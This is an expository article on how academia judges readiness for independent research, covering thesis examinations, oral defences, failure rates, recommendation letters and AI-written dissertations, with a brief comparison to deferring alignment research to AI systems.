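# Judging readiness for independent research, in academia and for AI alignment researchers

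## What it means to be ready for independent research

Independent research is research in which the researcher chooses the question, method and interpretation without needing a supervisor's approval. Few scientists start out with that freedom. A doctoral student works under an advisor, and after the degree usually spends some years on a project that somebody else designed. Universities and funders reduce supervision gradually. Each time, they have to make a readiness judgement, which is a decision in advance that someone can do a kind of work with less supervision.

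Few people dispute that doctoral programmes should train independent scientists. In *Faculty Beliefs about the Goals of Doctoral Education in Chemistry* (Nayyar, Donkor and Harshman, 2026), a survey of research-active chemistry faculty in the United States, 97% of respondents agreed that this is a primary goal of their doctoral programme. Only 202 of the 4,203 people on the mailing list replied, so the respondents may be those who care most about doctoral training.

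The meaning of "independent" is less settled. American biomedicine used to consider researchers independent once they had a tenure-track post (a fixed-term faculty job that can become permanent) and a first R01, the main grant that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives to individual investigators. The National Research Council's *Bridges to Independence* (2005) called that test outdated and defined independence as the freedom to define the problem or to choose the approach to it. It added that an independent scientist may work inside a large team, without a separate laboratory or separate money. This definition is better, but applying it is harder than checking a CV for a post and a grant.

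Independence also depends partly on other people. *Becoming Biomedical Faculty* (Hijara, Jones and colleagues, 2026) followed 40 biomedical researchers from their training into faculty posts, and treats independence as a mix of skill, opportunity and desire. Advisors largely control the opportunity. One postdoctoral researcher said his advisor offered him a more independent project, then took it back once he had started. Someone with a thin record of independent work may therefore have lacked either the ability or the opportunity to do it.

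### Skill, judgement and honesty

Independent research takes at least technical skill, research judgement and honesty about one's results. Technical skill is the ability to carry out a method properly. Research judgement is the ability to decide which questions matter, which methods fit and what results show when no rule gives the answer. Honesty about results means reporting what happened, including failed runs and remaining doubts.

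People can have technical skill, good scientific judgment or integrity without the others, and some training schemes rate them separately. *Competency-based assessment for the training of PhD students and early-career scientists* (Verderame, Freedman and colleagues) proposes ten competencies for a PhD scientist. It lists following and troubleshooting a protocol under experimental skills, recognising important questions and interpreting data under critical thinking, and integrity under its own heading. *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) describes how mentors at Vanderbilt University score each new PhD on ten items. Technical ability is one item and imagination in experimental design and interpretation is another, but honesty is not on the list. That may be because mentors have little evidence to judge it by, since an honest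 student and a careful liar hand in similar-looking results.

Judgement is hard to test for a different reason. Suppose a student uses the MTT assay to find out whether a drug kills cancer cells. She adds a yellow dye to the cells, waits a few hours while they turn it purple, dissolves the purple product and measures how much light it absorbs. Her technique is perfect and her repeats agree. The treated cells are as purple as the untreated ones, so she concludes that the drug does nothing.

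But the dye responds to the cells' metabolism, and she wanted to know how many had survived. Ghasemi, Turnbull and colleagues (2021), in *The MTT Assay*, note that a few very active cells can give the same reading as many sluggish ones. They cite work in which the chemotherapy drug cisplatin raised the dye reaction per cell more than tenfold, because cells that stopped dividing grew huge and stayed active. In one condition of their own tests, doubling the number of prostate cancer cells raised the reading by only 5%. Some chemicals even turn the dye purple with no living cells present (*Direct Chemical Interference with the MTT viability assay*, 2026), so the student's drug may be working very well.

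An examiner can check a student's procedure line by line against the protocol, but there is no protocol for noticing that an assay doesn't measure what she wants to know. The examiner could ask her whether MTT really measures survival, but that would give away most of the answer, and the examiner needs to know whether she would have thought of it alone. Larger judgements are even harder to assess. Whether a research question was worth five years of work may not be clear until long after the work is finished.

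Researchers who evaluate AI systems have run into the same difficulty when measuring what they usually call "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated taste from technique by having the AI model under test design experiments and interpret results while a second, fixed AI agent wrote all the code. Human experts worked under the same arrangement. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the experts' results with less than half the computing time. However, Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the research problems and chose ones with quick, easily verified answers.

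AI models have done less well when they must choose what to work on. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI agents read a field's literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which fell well short of the choices that researchers in the same field made in 2026. Those choices are an imperfect standard, since whole fields can pursue the wrong thing. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had AI agents rank their own proposed experiments before running them, and could not show that their top choice was better than the one they had written down first.

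### From admission to the first grant

The academic sequence varies by country and field, but most researchers who lead their own work have passed through roughly the following stages.

| Step | Who decides | What they see | What a yes allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral admission | A faculty committee or the future advisor | Grades, letters, a personal statement, often an interview | Research under supervision |
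| Qualifying examination or thesis proposal | A small faculty committee | Exam answers or a research plan | Full-time work on the thesis |
| Thesis and defence | Examiners, often including outsiders | The thesis and the candidate's answers about it | The degree, but no money or laboratory |
| Postdoctoral post | The principal investigator who is hiring | Papers, letters, an interview | More daily freedom inside someone else's project |
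| Fellowship | A funder's reviewers | A proposal, a track record, letters | Some money of one's own, usually in a host's laboratory |
| Faculty post | A department and its university | Papers, a research plan, letters, a talk | The right to set a direction and supervise others |
| First major grant | Peer reviewers and the funder | A proposal, early results, a track record | Staff and equipment for a project of one's own |

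A principal investigator is the researcher who leads a funded project and is responsible for it. A thesis defence, called a viva in Britain, is a doctoral candidate's oral examination on their thesis. Advisors' letters contribute to nearly every step of the assessment rather than forming a separate one. They matter because the advisor is often the only person who has watched the candidate work.

Researchers judged ready for independence can have less freedom than their new title suggests. In 2005, the National Research Council found that almost all postdoctoral researchers in American biomedicine were paid from grants made to someone else, and that some had to spend all their time on that person's research plan. The median age of PhD researchers who won their first NIH grant in 2002 was 42. Many never get that far. Hijara and colleagues cite a figure of 15% for the share of biomedical PhDs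 who reach a tenure-track post within six years of graduating.

The long apprenticeship also makes a publication record harder to interpret. Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers mostly work on projects that other people designed. In *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data*, van den Besselaar and Sandström (2019) point out that a strong list of papers may therefore be "borrowed" from an excellent team. They propose using publication data to check how far a researcher has moved away from the former advisor's topics and co-authors.

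Verderame and colleagues write that European doctorates rely more on one final assessment, while American programmes assess students several times before the defence. Neither system has many outside standards. The American bodies that accredit universities ask each programme to have learning objectives but do not say what a PhD graduate must be able to do. Medicine is stricter. Some medical schools now let trainees take on each "entrustable professional activity", a defined piece of professional work, once they have shown competence in it.

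Swedish universities formally decide whether a researcher is independent some years after the doctorate, when the researcher applies for the rank of docent. Under the Karolinska Institute's rules, which van den Besselaar and Sandström quote, applicants can show independence by having pursued a consistent research line of their own since the dissertation, or by having been responsible for supervising a doctoral student. In December 2023, the Council of the European Union recommended that employers sort all researchers into four profiles. The first covers people working under supervision up to the PhD, and the second covers those with a PhD but no significant independence yet. The third covers "established" researchers, who can develop their own research, attract funding and lead a group, and the fourth covers recognised leaders of a field. The third profile combines abilities that don't always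 occur together, since someone can have excellent research judgement but be very bad at raising money.

### Readiness judgements as forecasts

Assessors who judge readiness have seen someone work with supervision and must predict how that person will work without it. Explaining how good these predictions are requires some vocabulary from the study of tests.

Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different assessors give the same work the same rating. If two examiners disagree about whether a thesis should pass, the result depends on who examines it. Vague scales increase such disagreement, so Verderame and colleagues replaced ratings such as "poor" and "excellent" with descriptions of behaviour that an advisor can observe. They had not yet tried their scheme on any students when they published it.

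Assessors can agree and still be wrong, because they may share a mistake. For example, Van den Besselaar and Sandström cite research in which evaluators often saw women as dependent on their supervisors and men as independent, even when the men had followed their supervisors' line of research.

A rating's predictive validity is its correlation with later performance. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship, and fairly small values can matter in practice. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* (Bridgeman and Cline, 2022) examines two selective chemistry doctoral programmes and the GRE, a standardised test for admission to American graduate schools. The correlation between mathematics scores and dropping out was only −0.18, but 30% of students in the bottom quarter of scores dropped out, compared with 14% in the top quarter.

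Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when researchers can observe only people who passed an earlier selection. The GRE is again a good case. Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*, found that scores at Vanderbilt did not predict who would pass the qualifying examination, finish the PhD or publish more first-author papers. Bridgeman and Cline object that hardly anyone in such a programme has a low score, so the data cannot show how low scorers would have done. (Bridgeman works for the organisation that runs the test, but the point is sound whoever makes it.)

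A standard formula gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose that selection depends on the score alone, and that the link between score and performance is a straight line with even scatter around it. Let ρ be the correlation among everyone, and k the spread of scores in the selected group divided by the spread among everyone. The correlation in the selected group is then

r = kρ / √(1 − ρ² + k²ρ²)

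In the engineering programmes that Bridgeman and Cline examined, the standard deviation of mathematics scores was about 4 points, against 9.5 for all test takers, so k, the ratio of the two, is about 0.42. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of those students would find about 0.24. Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one, and *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* (2025) notes that many scholars recommend a correction of this kind. Bridgeman and Cline warn that it becomes unreliable when the restriction is as severe as in their data.

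Sealy and colleagues tried to avoid the problem. They followed 32 students whom Vanderbilt had admitted without considering their GRE scores, which ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile. Twenty-eight earned a PhD. Sealy and colleagues conclude that the data rule out even a mild relationship between scores and later results, which seems too strong. By their own estimate, 20 extra percentile points in mathematics could go with anything from 5% fewer publications to 39% more. The admissions committee had also chosen these students for their letters, statements and interviews, so the low scorers who got in were probably exceptional in other ways. *A ’compensatory selection’ effect with standardized tests* (2022) describes how this kind of selection can hide a real correlation even when the scores cover the full range.

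Range restriction is a bigger problem for readiness judgements than for admission tests. An applicant rejected by one university may still do a doctorate at another, where someone can track how they do. But researchers who never get independence cannot show how well they would have used it. Those who do get it also get money, time and students, which help them produce a good record, so their later success is weak evidence that the assessors chose well.

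### Alignment research and deference to AI

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Some of it is ordinary engineering with clear answers. Other parts depend on judgement, such as deciding whether good behaviour in a test is evidence of good behaviour in a situation too dangerous to try out. Deference means acting on an AI system's research conclusions or decisions without being able to check them fully. It can be partial, with people trusting a system on some tasks and still checking it on others.

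People propose handing alignment research to AI systems largely because they worry about speed. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that as AI systems improve, refusing to defer to them becomes uncompetitive and eventually infeasible. AI systems about as able as the best human experts might work more than 30 times faster, and they could work on making their successors safe. The essay also warns that deferring in a rush would carry huge risks, and that gaining more time would be much better.

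In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe a typical version of the plan, though they doubt it is safe. AI agents start by running experiments and writing code, while people choose the research directions and weigh the evidence. The agents do more of the work with each generation, and they take over primary responsibility once they outperform people at all the relevant tasks. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human researchers' position in the later stages to that of a funding body evaluating the results of a grant.

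## Examining the thesis and its author

In a doctoral examination, outsiders judge several years of supervised work from one long document and, in most countries, one conversation. They have to decide whether the thesis is good enough and, at least in theory, whether its author can do research without an advisor. In Times Higher Education's *Tips for doctoral examiners* (2015), Pam Denicolo, an emeritus professor at the University of Reading, said the focus had moved over 15 years from the thesis to the developing researcher. She said examiners now wanted evidence that "this person can be let loose on research all by themselves".

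Examiners seem to differ on whether they are judging only the thesis or its author too. Mullins and Kiley (2002), in *It's a PhD, not a Nobel Prize*, interviewed 30 experienced examiners at Australian universities. All four from the humanities said they were examining the text. The mathematicians and engineers, and most of the scientists and social scientists, thought it useful to be able to question the candidate about anything unclear, which suggests they were judging the person too. The difference matters because a heavily guided student can produce an excellent thesis.

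### Choosing the examiners

The advisor often has a large say in who examines the thesis. Under the rules in Adelaide University's *Examination*, the advisor nominates three people and the university appoints two. Both must come from outside the university, and neither may have worked closely with the candidate or the advisors in the past five years. The candidate can object to a name but cannot veto it. British candidates usually face one examiner from their own university and one from elsewhere. In the United States, the thesis goes to a committee that normally includes the advisor and whose members may have been commenting on drafts for years. They know the candidate better than an outsider would, but they are partly judging their own advice.

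Conflict-of-interest rules do not stop examiners from knowing the advisor by reputation. One person Mullins and Kiley interviewed said of a thesis from a respected colleague's group, "I haven't even read the thesis but I know it will be OK", before softening this to an expectation. If two examiners rely on the same advisor's reputation, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to.

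A famous advisor doesn't always help, though. Some examiners were harsher on a poor thesis from a strong department, because they saw less excuse for it. They also gave students from little-known departments more personal credit for good work, because those students had probably done it without much help.

### Reading and applying the criteria

Each examiner reads the thesis alone. Most examiners in Mullins and Kiley's study spent the equivalent of three or four full days on it, often at night or at weekends. They typically began with the abstract, introduction, conclusion and references. Then they read the whole thesis, taking notes, and went back to see whether it had answered their questions.

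Next, each examiner writes a report. The University of Auckland's *Doctoral Examination Procedures* require these reports to be separate, and Adelaide does not tell examiners who else it has nominated. Keeping examiners apart makes sense because those who have already talked may not give independent opinions. Most of the Australian examiners liked working this way, but one thought that examiners who reached different verdicts should talk to each other instead of leaving the university to send the thesis to a third examiner.

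The official criteria are short. The University of Leeds' *Additional information for examiners* requires "evidence of originality and independent critical ability and matter suitable for publication", and tells examiners to expect what a capable, diligent researcher could do in three years of full-time study. Under the University of Sydney's *Thesis and examination of higher degrees by research policy*, a thesis should be "an original contribution to your field" and "demonstrate independent critical ability".

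These criteria leave nearly everything to the examiner. Neither university says how much originality is enough. A chemist who gets a known reaction to work with a cheaper catalyst has done something original, and so has one who discovers a new type of reaction. The universities also don't explain how to tell whether a student has independent critical ability or relied on the advisor's.

Only a third of the experienced examiners Mullins and Kiley interviewed took a university's own criteria into account when judging a thesis. The others relied on their own sense of the standard in their field, which they had built up by supervising students and reading other theses.

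Written criteria have the most influence on new examiners, who have fewer theses to compare with. Kiley and Mullins (2004), in *Examining the examiners*, drew on interviews with 26 examiners and supervisors and found that less experienced examiners paid more attention to the university's criteria and to the pass-or-fail decision. These examiners were unsure of the boundaries of very good and very poor work, and were more likely to think back to their own time as students.

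### What examiners notice

Mullins and Kiley found that examiners had usually formed an impression of a thesis by the end of the second or third chapter, and often by the end of the literature review. The impression could change, and some examiners remembered candidates who had rescued a thesis after a bad start. But it affected how they read the rest. One scientist said he relaxed if the second chapter was good and became much more critical if it wasn't.

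"Sloppy" was one of the examiners' most common words for a weak thesis. They meant typing errors, wrong references and mistakes in calculations, which they took as signs that the research itself might be careless. They also complained of incoherent arguments, poor understanding of theory, and candidates who had researched the wrong problem or could not explain at the end what they had argued. They described the best theses with words like "elegant" and "sparkle".

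Sloppiness is a reasonable warning sign, but a tidy thesis is weak evidence of research judgement. The imagined student from earlier used the MTT assay, a dye test for metabolism, to find out whether a drug killed cancer cells. Even with perfect tables and complete references, her conclusion would still be wrong.

Mullins and Kiley relied on examiners' own accounts of how they judge, and several interviewees said they probably had biases they didn't know about. Reports written for real examinations give a partial check on these accounts. Holbrook, Bourke and colleagues (2004), in *Qualities and Characteristics in the Written Reports of Doctoral Thesis Examiners*, collected 303 reports on 101 theses at one Australian university. The reports averaged three and a half pages. They sorted the text by subject, tested whether different coders put the same text in the same category, and considered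 a category stable at 90% agreement.

| Subject of the comment | Reports that mention it | Average share of a report's text |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and reporting of results | 89% | 43% |
| Quality of the writing and presentation | 73% | 5% |
| Significance and contribution | 69% | 9% |
| Methods and approach | 60% | 7% |
| Coverage of the literature | 53% | 4% |
| Editorial corrections | 50% | 8% |
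| Research questions and aims | 45% | 3% |
| Ethics | 2% | Almost none |

The examiners wrote at length about results and interpretation, and much less about the candidate's question and method. They spent about as much space on editorial corrections as on methods. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that this is because examiners concentrate on what they can still influence. A candidate can still rewrite the discussion chapter at that stage, but it is far too late to choose another question.

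That is a sensible way to improve a thesis, but it makes the reports a poor record of whether the candidate chose a good question, although an examiner who wrote nothing about the question may have thought it was good. It also fits how examiners see their task. About 29% of an average report was detailed advice on improving the work. Some positive overall judgement appeared in 80% of the reports, and a negative one in 16%.

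### What the defence adds

In Britain, a private oral defence has long followed the examiners' written reports. Many continental universities hold the defence in public, sometimes when the thesis is already final. American defences often combine a public talk with private questions from the committee. In Australia, the result usually depended on the examiners' reports alone. When Mullins and Kiley did their interviews, only a few Australian universities offered an oral examination, generally because an examiner was unsure about something in the thesis.

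British thesis defences are held in private, so few outsiders have watched them. For *A study of the PhD examination*, Houston (2018) observed ten defences in different subjects at six institutions and interviewed 43 people about the process. Eleven of them roughly estimated how much each part counted, on average giving the thesis about 80% of the weight and the defence 20%. One examiner gave the defence only 5%. Another said it mattered far more than the thesis, because a weak candidate with a very good thesis had probably had an advisor who did much of the writing.

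In most cases the defence confirmed what the examiners already thought. Houston saw it make a difference when the thesis had left them in doubt. One candidate's statistical analysis was inadequate, and the thesis did not make clear why. The examiners' questions revealed that the candidate didn't know enough statistics, and they asked for major corrections instead of the minor ones that had seemed likely. In another case the thesis was relatively poor, but the candidate turned out to have worked largely alone and often had to look for help elsewhere. The examiners became more confident as the candidate answered their questions, and recommended the degree.

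The second case shows why a thesis is hard to interpret without its author. Examiners reading a thin set of results cannot tell whether the student chose badly or had bad luck, bad equipment or a bad advisor. One examiner told Houston about a former laboratory technician whose thesis lacked depth. The examiners learned by questioning the candidate that he or she had started a new project after a three-month delay and had met problems every year. They decided that the advisors should have suggested something less risky. This was useful to know, but it also meant that the advisors' judgement had shaped the project.

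Examiners can also use a defence to test how candidates respond to unexpected questions. Storey (2026), in *When AI writes the doctoral thesis*, wants examiners to ask fewer questions that confirm what the thesis contains and more that make candidates reason on the spot. The student with the dye test could easily prepare an answer to "Why did you use the MTT assay?" A better question would be "What result would have made you doubt your conclusion?" It doesn't mention metabolism or survival, so she would have to find the weakness herself. If she could not, the examiner could give her a hint and see how far she got.

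Ten defences are too few to show how often any of this happens. Houston used the cases that were available and thought they were unlikely to include difficult defences. *Preserving doctoral integrity*, a 2025 study of defences in three locations, found considerable differences in how universities ran them. Fawcett (2026), in *Rethinking doctoral assessment for a changing PhD*, accepts that candidates can use the defence to explain their decisions and show that the work is theirs. But she points out that questioning is inconsistent, and that the format may put anxious or neurodivergent candidates at a disadvantage. Examiners who mistake nerves for ignorance will judge readiness less accurately.

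### Why so few candidates fail

Examiners have more choices than pass and fail. Leeds gives them nine. They can recommend the PhD without corrections, with editorial corrections, with minor corrections, or only after the candidate has revised and resubmitted the thesis. They can make the same four recommendations for a lower degree, the MPhil, or recommend no degree. Adelaide has four outcomes and does not allow a lower degree in place of the PhD. Candidates there get six weeks for ordinary amendments and up to six months for a major revision, and can resubmit only once.

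Outright failure is very rare. Only two of the 303 reports that Holbrook and colleagues analysed recommended it. Mullins and Kiley's 30 examiners had read more than 300 theses between them and reported ten failures, or about 3%. These examiners were eminent, and advisors seldom send such examiners a poor thesis. Ten of the 14 British examiners who gave figures to Houston had never failed anyone.

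Examiners demand revisions much more often, but estimates vary widely. Some of Houston's examiners and supervisors had never seen a candidate sent away to make major corrections, while one supervisor estimated that a third of candidates were. The labels "major" and "minor" are also inconsistent. One examiner had made a candidate redo an analysis but called the change minor because the conclusions stayed the same.

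Defenders of the final examination usually say that almost nobody fails it because weak candidates never reach it, not because it is a formality. They say that advisors hold back weak theses and that annual reviews persuade other students to leave. Some evidence supports this. Houston cites estimates by England's higher education funding council that between 71% and 82% of full-time research students would eventually finish. One interviewee said that in their field only eight or nine of every 15 students reached the final examination.

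But students also leave because they run out of money, fall ill or find a better job, so a high dropout rate doesn't prove that universities are removing the right people. The earlier tests may also be easy to pass. A former life sciences faculty member, writing as pracheeac in *Free the PhD*, says that almost no one fails American qualifying examinations either, though they are supposed to test rigorously whether students are ready for independent research.

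Examiners also have reasons unrelated to quality for passing candidates. Houston's interviewees mentioned sympathy for someone who had spent four or five years on the work, the fees paid by overseas students, and pressure from funders who want a finished PhD. Bernard Berelson, whom Houston quotes, wrote in 1960 that by the time of the defence at an American university, failing the candidate also meant embarrassing the sponsor, the committee and the department. A few interviewees thought more candidates should fail or receive a lower degree, although most believed the decisions they had been involved in were correct.

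An invented example helps to separate the quality of the examiners from the quality of the candidates. Suppose examiners refuse 60% of candidates who are not ready for independent research, and wrongly refuse 1% of those who are. Suppose also that 95% of candidates are ready. Out of 10,000 candidates:

- 9,500 are ready, and 9,405 of them pass.
- 500 are unready, and 200 of them pass.

So 9,405 of the 9,605 people who pass are ready, or about 98%. If only half the candidates were ready, the same examiners would pass 4,950 ready candidates and 2,000 unready ones, so only about 71% of those who pass would be ready.

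In symbols, let b be the share of candidates who are ready, c the share of unready candidates whom examiners refuse, and f the share of ready candidates whom they wrongly refuse. The share of successful candidates who are ready is

b(1 − f) / [b(1 − f) + (1 − b)(1 − c)]

In the first case the examiners refuse about 4% of all candidates, and most of those they refuse are unready. So a low failure rate doesn't prove either that an examination is useless or that it works. Examiners who refused 4% of candidates at random would have the same failure rate, and 95% of those they passed would still be ready. Most of the assurance in this case comes from whatever happened before the examination, because 95% of candidates were already ready and the examination raised that figure only to 98%.

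The real figures are lower still. If examiners recommended failure for 60% of unready candidates, two such recommendations in 303 reports would imply that only about 1% of candidates were unready. That is possible after years of supervision, but examiners probably recommend failure for far fewer than 60% and ask the rest to revise. Revision can turn a bad thesis into a good one, but the revised thesis is weaker evidence about its author, because a candidate who passes by following several pages of instructions has mainly shown that they can follow instructions.

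Nobody can tell from failure rates whether examiners' judgements predict candidates' later research. That would take a study that followed candidates for years after the examination, including some whom the examiners had wanted to refuse. Mullins and Kiley, Holbrook and colleagues, and Houston all studied how examiners reach their judgements, but did not check those judgements against the candidates' later research.

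### When AI can write the thesis

AI has made the written thesis weaker evidence of readiness for independent research. *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg, 2026) quotes a working paper by Daniel Gross, Dror Shvadron and Hansen Zhang, who looked for AI-generated writing in nearly all American science and engineering dissertations from 2019 to 2026. They analyzed every abstract and used a sample of complete dissertations to confirm that the abstracts were a good guide to the rest. They found no AI writing before 2023, but found it in 29% of dissertations filed in 2026.

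At Weinberg's request, the same team examined philosophy dissertations. The share of abstracts containing AI writing rose from 1.3% in 2024 to 7.8% in 2025, and was 11.1% in the part of the 2026 group they had analysed. They counted an abstract as containing AI writing if the detection software attributed more than 2% of its text to AI.

These figures don't show what the AI did. AI writing was more common among students from non-English-speaking countries, some of whom may only have wanted help with their English. A detector can also miss AI use that matters more, such as when a candidate writes every sentence but an AI system chose the method and interpreted the results.

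Some of the signs that examiners used to rely on have lost value because AI can remove typing errors, fix references and write a fluent literature review, which is where many examiners form their first impression. Unready candidates whose drafts would once have alarmed their advisors may now submit, and examiners may catch fewer of them. In the invented example, if the share of candidates who were ready fell from 95% to 80%, and examiners refused 30% of the unready ones instead of 60%, about 85% of those who passed would be ready, down from 98%.

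Australian universities have been making oral examinations compulsory, but AI is not the only reason and may not be the main one. At the University of Adelaide, now part of Adelaide University, the requirement covers doctoral students who started from July 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Australian National University (ANU) requires an oral examination for students who started from July 2024. ANU (2025) cites international standards and a better experience for candidates. The University of Melbourne has the same requirement for students starting from 2025 (*Understanding the viva examination*). Its *Graduate Research Training Policy FAQs* list the requirement among changes that also removed the third examiner and ended examiners' anonymity after submission. Sydney's requirement applies to students starting from 2026.

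The University of Sydney's *Oral exams for research units of study in honours degrees* treats the honours dissertation, a shorter research project done before any doctorate, as work in which the university cannot restrict AI use. Honours students who started in 2026 or later must therefore take an oral exam, in which examiners check that the students did the work as described and acknowledged any help from AI.

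Other universities have changed what they expect of candidates and examiners. Under the University of Auckland's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Doctoral Research Guidelines*, doctoral candidates who have used AI should be ready to explain and justify their research decisions at the oral examination. Auckland also tells supervisors not to run candidates' writing through AI detectors. *Gen AI strategies for research training* (2025), from the Australian higher education regulator TEQSA, calls for proper documentation of AI use and for training supervisors. The Australian Catholic University's *Generative AI* page advises examiners to consider what candidates have declared about their use of AI. Both that page and Monash University's *Guidance on Generative AI* bar examiners from using AI themselves.

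Some academics have responded by withdrawing from examining. In *I am no longer chairing defenses or joining committees* (2025), an academic describes learning, the day before chairing a defence, that the candidate had written part of the thesis with AI. The academic now refuses to serve when students use AI for their writing, and considers reading and perhaps editing the output a poor use of limited training time. If many good examiners did the same, candidates would face less experienced ones.

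More oral examination is a sensible response, but it has weaknesses. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence* (Hurst, 2026) warns that universities replacing essays with oral examinations may end up marking fluent speech instead of understanding, and so penalise students who stammer. The International Center for Academic Integrity has published a warning that wearable AI devices may undermine oral examinations too. Universities can address this by holding the defence in person and checking for devices, though many now allow candidates to attend online.

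A harder problem is that candidates can learn to defend work they didn't originate. Someone who spends three months studying an AI-written thesis could understand it well enough to explain each choice and even answer some unexpected questions. That would show real knowledge of the subject, but not that the candidate could have chosen the question or noticed a flaw in the first experiment. Examiners meet the candidate years after those decisions and depend largely on the advisor for an account of who made them.

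## Reading advisors' letters

Examiners usually meet a doctoral candidate once, but the advisor has watched the candidate work for years and has seen the experiments that failed and the ideas that never reached a paper. When the candidate applies for a job, the advisor describes some of this in a confidential letter to the employer.

Selectors give these letters a lot of weight. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions*, a review of how universities choose graduate students, cites surveys from 1971 to 2004 in which psychology departments rated letters the most important item in an application. *Pearls of wisdom for aspiring physician-scientist residency applicants and program directors* reports that directors of research programmes for doctors said they put significant emphasis on the thesis advisor's letter, which was often the only place they could find evidence of resilience.

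An advisor can also say who made the decisions behind a piece of research. Suppose the student with the dye test had realised that MTT measures metabolism, and had counted the surviving cells before drawing a conclusion. Another student might have counted them only because the advisor told her to. Their papers would look the same, and only someone who had worked with them could tell an employer whose idea the count was.

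But the advisor has only seen the candidate work under supervision. The more freedom advisors give their students, the more they learn about the students' research judgement. An advisor who plans every experiment learns mainly whether a student follows instructions well, and may still sincerely write that the student is ready to lead a laboratory.

### What distorts a letter

Advisors usually want their students to do well, and a good placement also reflects well on the advisor. The advisor trained the candidate and decided when the thesis was ready to submit, so the letter is partly a review of the advisor's own work, much like a developer's assessment of its own AI system.

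Slonimczyk (2025), in *This Candidate is [MASK]*, reviews what economic theory predicts about such referees. They have a reason to exaggerate because they compete to place their candidates, but they also have reputations to protect because they will be recommending other people next year. It isn't obvious which motive is stronger, and in one model Slonimczyk cites, referees who care about their reputations may still lie.

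Candidates also choose most of their referees. NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* points out that people don't ask for letters from those who dislike them, and that many referees decline if they could write only a weak letter. A candidate can easily leave out a committee member who thought the thesis was poor, but leaving out the advisor is harder because employers will wonder why.

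As a result, nearly everyone gets high praise. *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) examined the ratings that came with letters for 251 biomedical PhD students at the University of North Carolina. Referees chose from five labels, with "exceptional" scored as 1, "outstanding" as 2 and "below average" as 5. The average score was 1.74, so the typical student was rated somewhat better than "outstanding". These students had all won places on a selective programme, but the labels still left referees little room to distinguish the best from the good.

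*Rethinking Graduate Admissions* describes an experiment in which people were more likely to hire candidates with inflated letters, even when they knew about the inflation. An advisor who writes an honest letter may therefore hurt the student's chances. *Inflated Letters of Recommendation* (2011), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, describes a practice of asking letter writers to delete explicit rankings that place the candidate below others. Readers value those rankings, so deleting them removes some of the most useful information in the letter.

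Customs also differ between fields. The best data come from economics, where candidates typically send the same letters to every employer, so researchers with one employer's files can see the letters most other employers saw. *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2024) covers 6,362 letters for 2,227 candidates who applied to a large American research institution in the 2018 to 2021 hiring rounds. The letters averaged 1,154 words, but those for finance candidates were about 157 words shorter than those for most other candidates. Letters for macroeconomists used fewer words such as "outstanding" and "superb". A committee comparing a macroeconomist with a labour economist could mistake these customs for a difference in quality.

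Referees also describe men and women differently. Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda (2023), in *Gender Differences in Reference Letters*, studied almost 12,000 letters for more than 3,700 candidates who applied to a British economics department between 2017 and 2021. They focused on the end of each letter, where the referee sums up the candidate's ability and prospects. Letters for women used more "grindstone" terms, such as "hardworking" and "determined", and in some of the tests fewer words about ability. The difference persisted when they compared letters by the same referee. Among candidates who took academic jobs, those whose letters emphasised grindstone qualities tended to go to less prestigious institutions, but only if they were women.

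Hirtle and Kovner found a larger gap for Asian candidates, whose letters were about 9% shorter and 30% to 40% less likely to recommend them to a top department. This gap remained when Hirtle and Kovner compared letters by the same writer, but the gap in top recommendations for women became too small to distinguish from chance. Outside economics, Dalal, Randall and colleagues (2022) analysed more than 37,000 letters for graduate school applicants and found some systematic differences by gender and race.

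These patterns don't prove that referees are biased, because nobody has a separate measure of how good each candidate was. But a committee shouldn't assume that equally able candidates get equally strong letters.

### What experienced readers look for

Almost every letter is positive, so readers learn more from the specific claims an advisor is willing to make than from general praise. In economics, most advisors name the kind of department that should hire the candidate. In Hirtle and Kovner's sample, 12% of the letters recommended a candidate to the very top departments, and 23% of candidates had at least one such letter.

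The wording can mislead a casual reader. An advisor who recommends someone to "all but the very best" departments is praising them strongly but leaving out the top departments. Hirtle and Kovner programmed their software to exclude such phrases. When they checked the results by hand, they still had to reverse 268 cases it had counted as top recommendations, often because the sentence was about something other than the candidate's prospects at a leading research department.

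Comparisons with earlier students are useful for the same reason. If an advisor writes that a candidate is better than a named student whom the department hired five years ago, the department can check that claim against its own experience, and the advisor risks some credibility by making it. "One of the best students I have taught" is much weaker evidence, particularly if the advisor writes it every year.

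*What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?* (2014) gives some support for looking at comparisons with peers. In each of three graduating classes at an American military medical school, the researchers compared 27 students elected to an honour society with the 27 who had the lowest grades. The honour society students were more likely to have had a letter that rated them "the best" among their peers, and letters for the students with the lowest grades more often included comments that weren't positive. Very few other features of the letters predicted which group a student was in, and the study measured success at medical school, not in research.

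Specific episodes are the best evidence of research judgement. "She has superb scientific instincts" could describe anyone. An advisor could instead write that the student distrusted a dye test everyone in the laboratory used, counted the cells over the advisor's objections, and turned out to be right. This shows who had the idea and how the student handled disagreement. It is also more credible, because advisors are unlikely to invent stories in which they were wrong.

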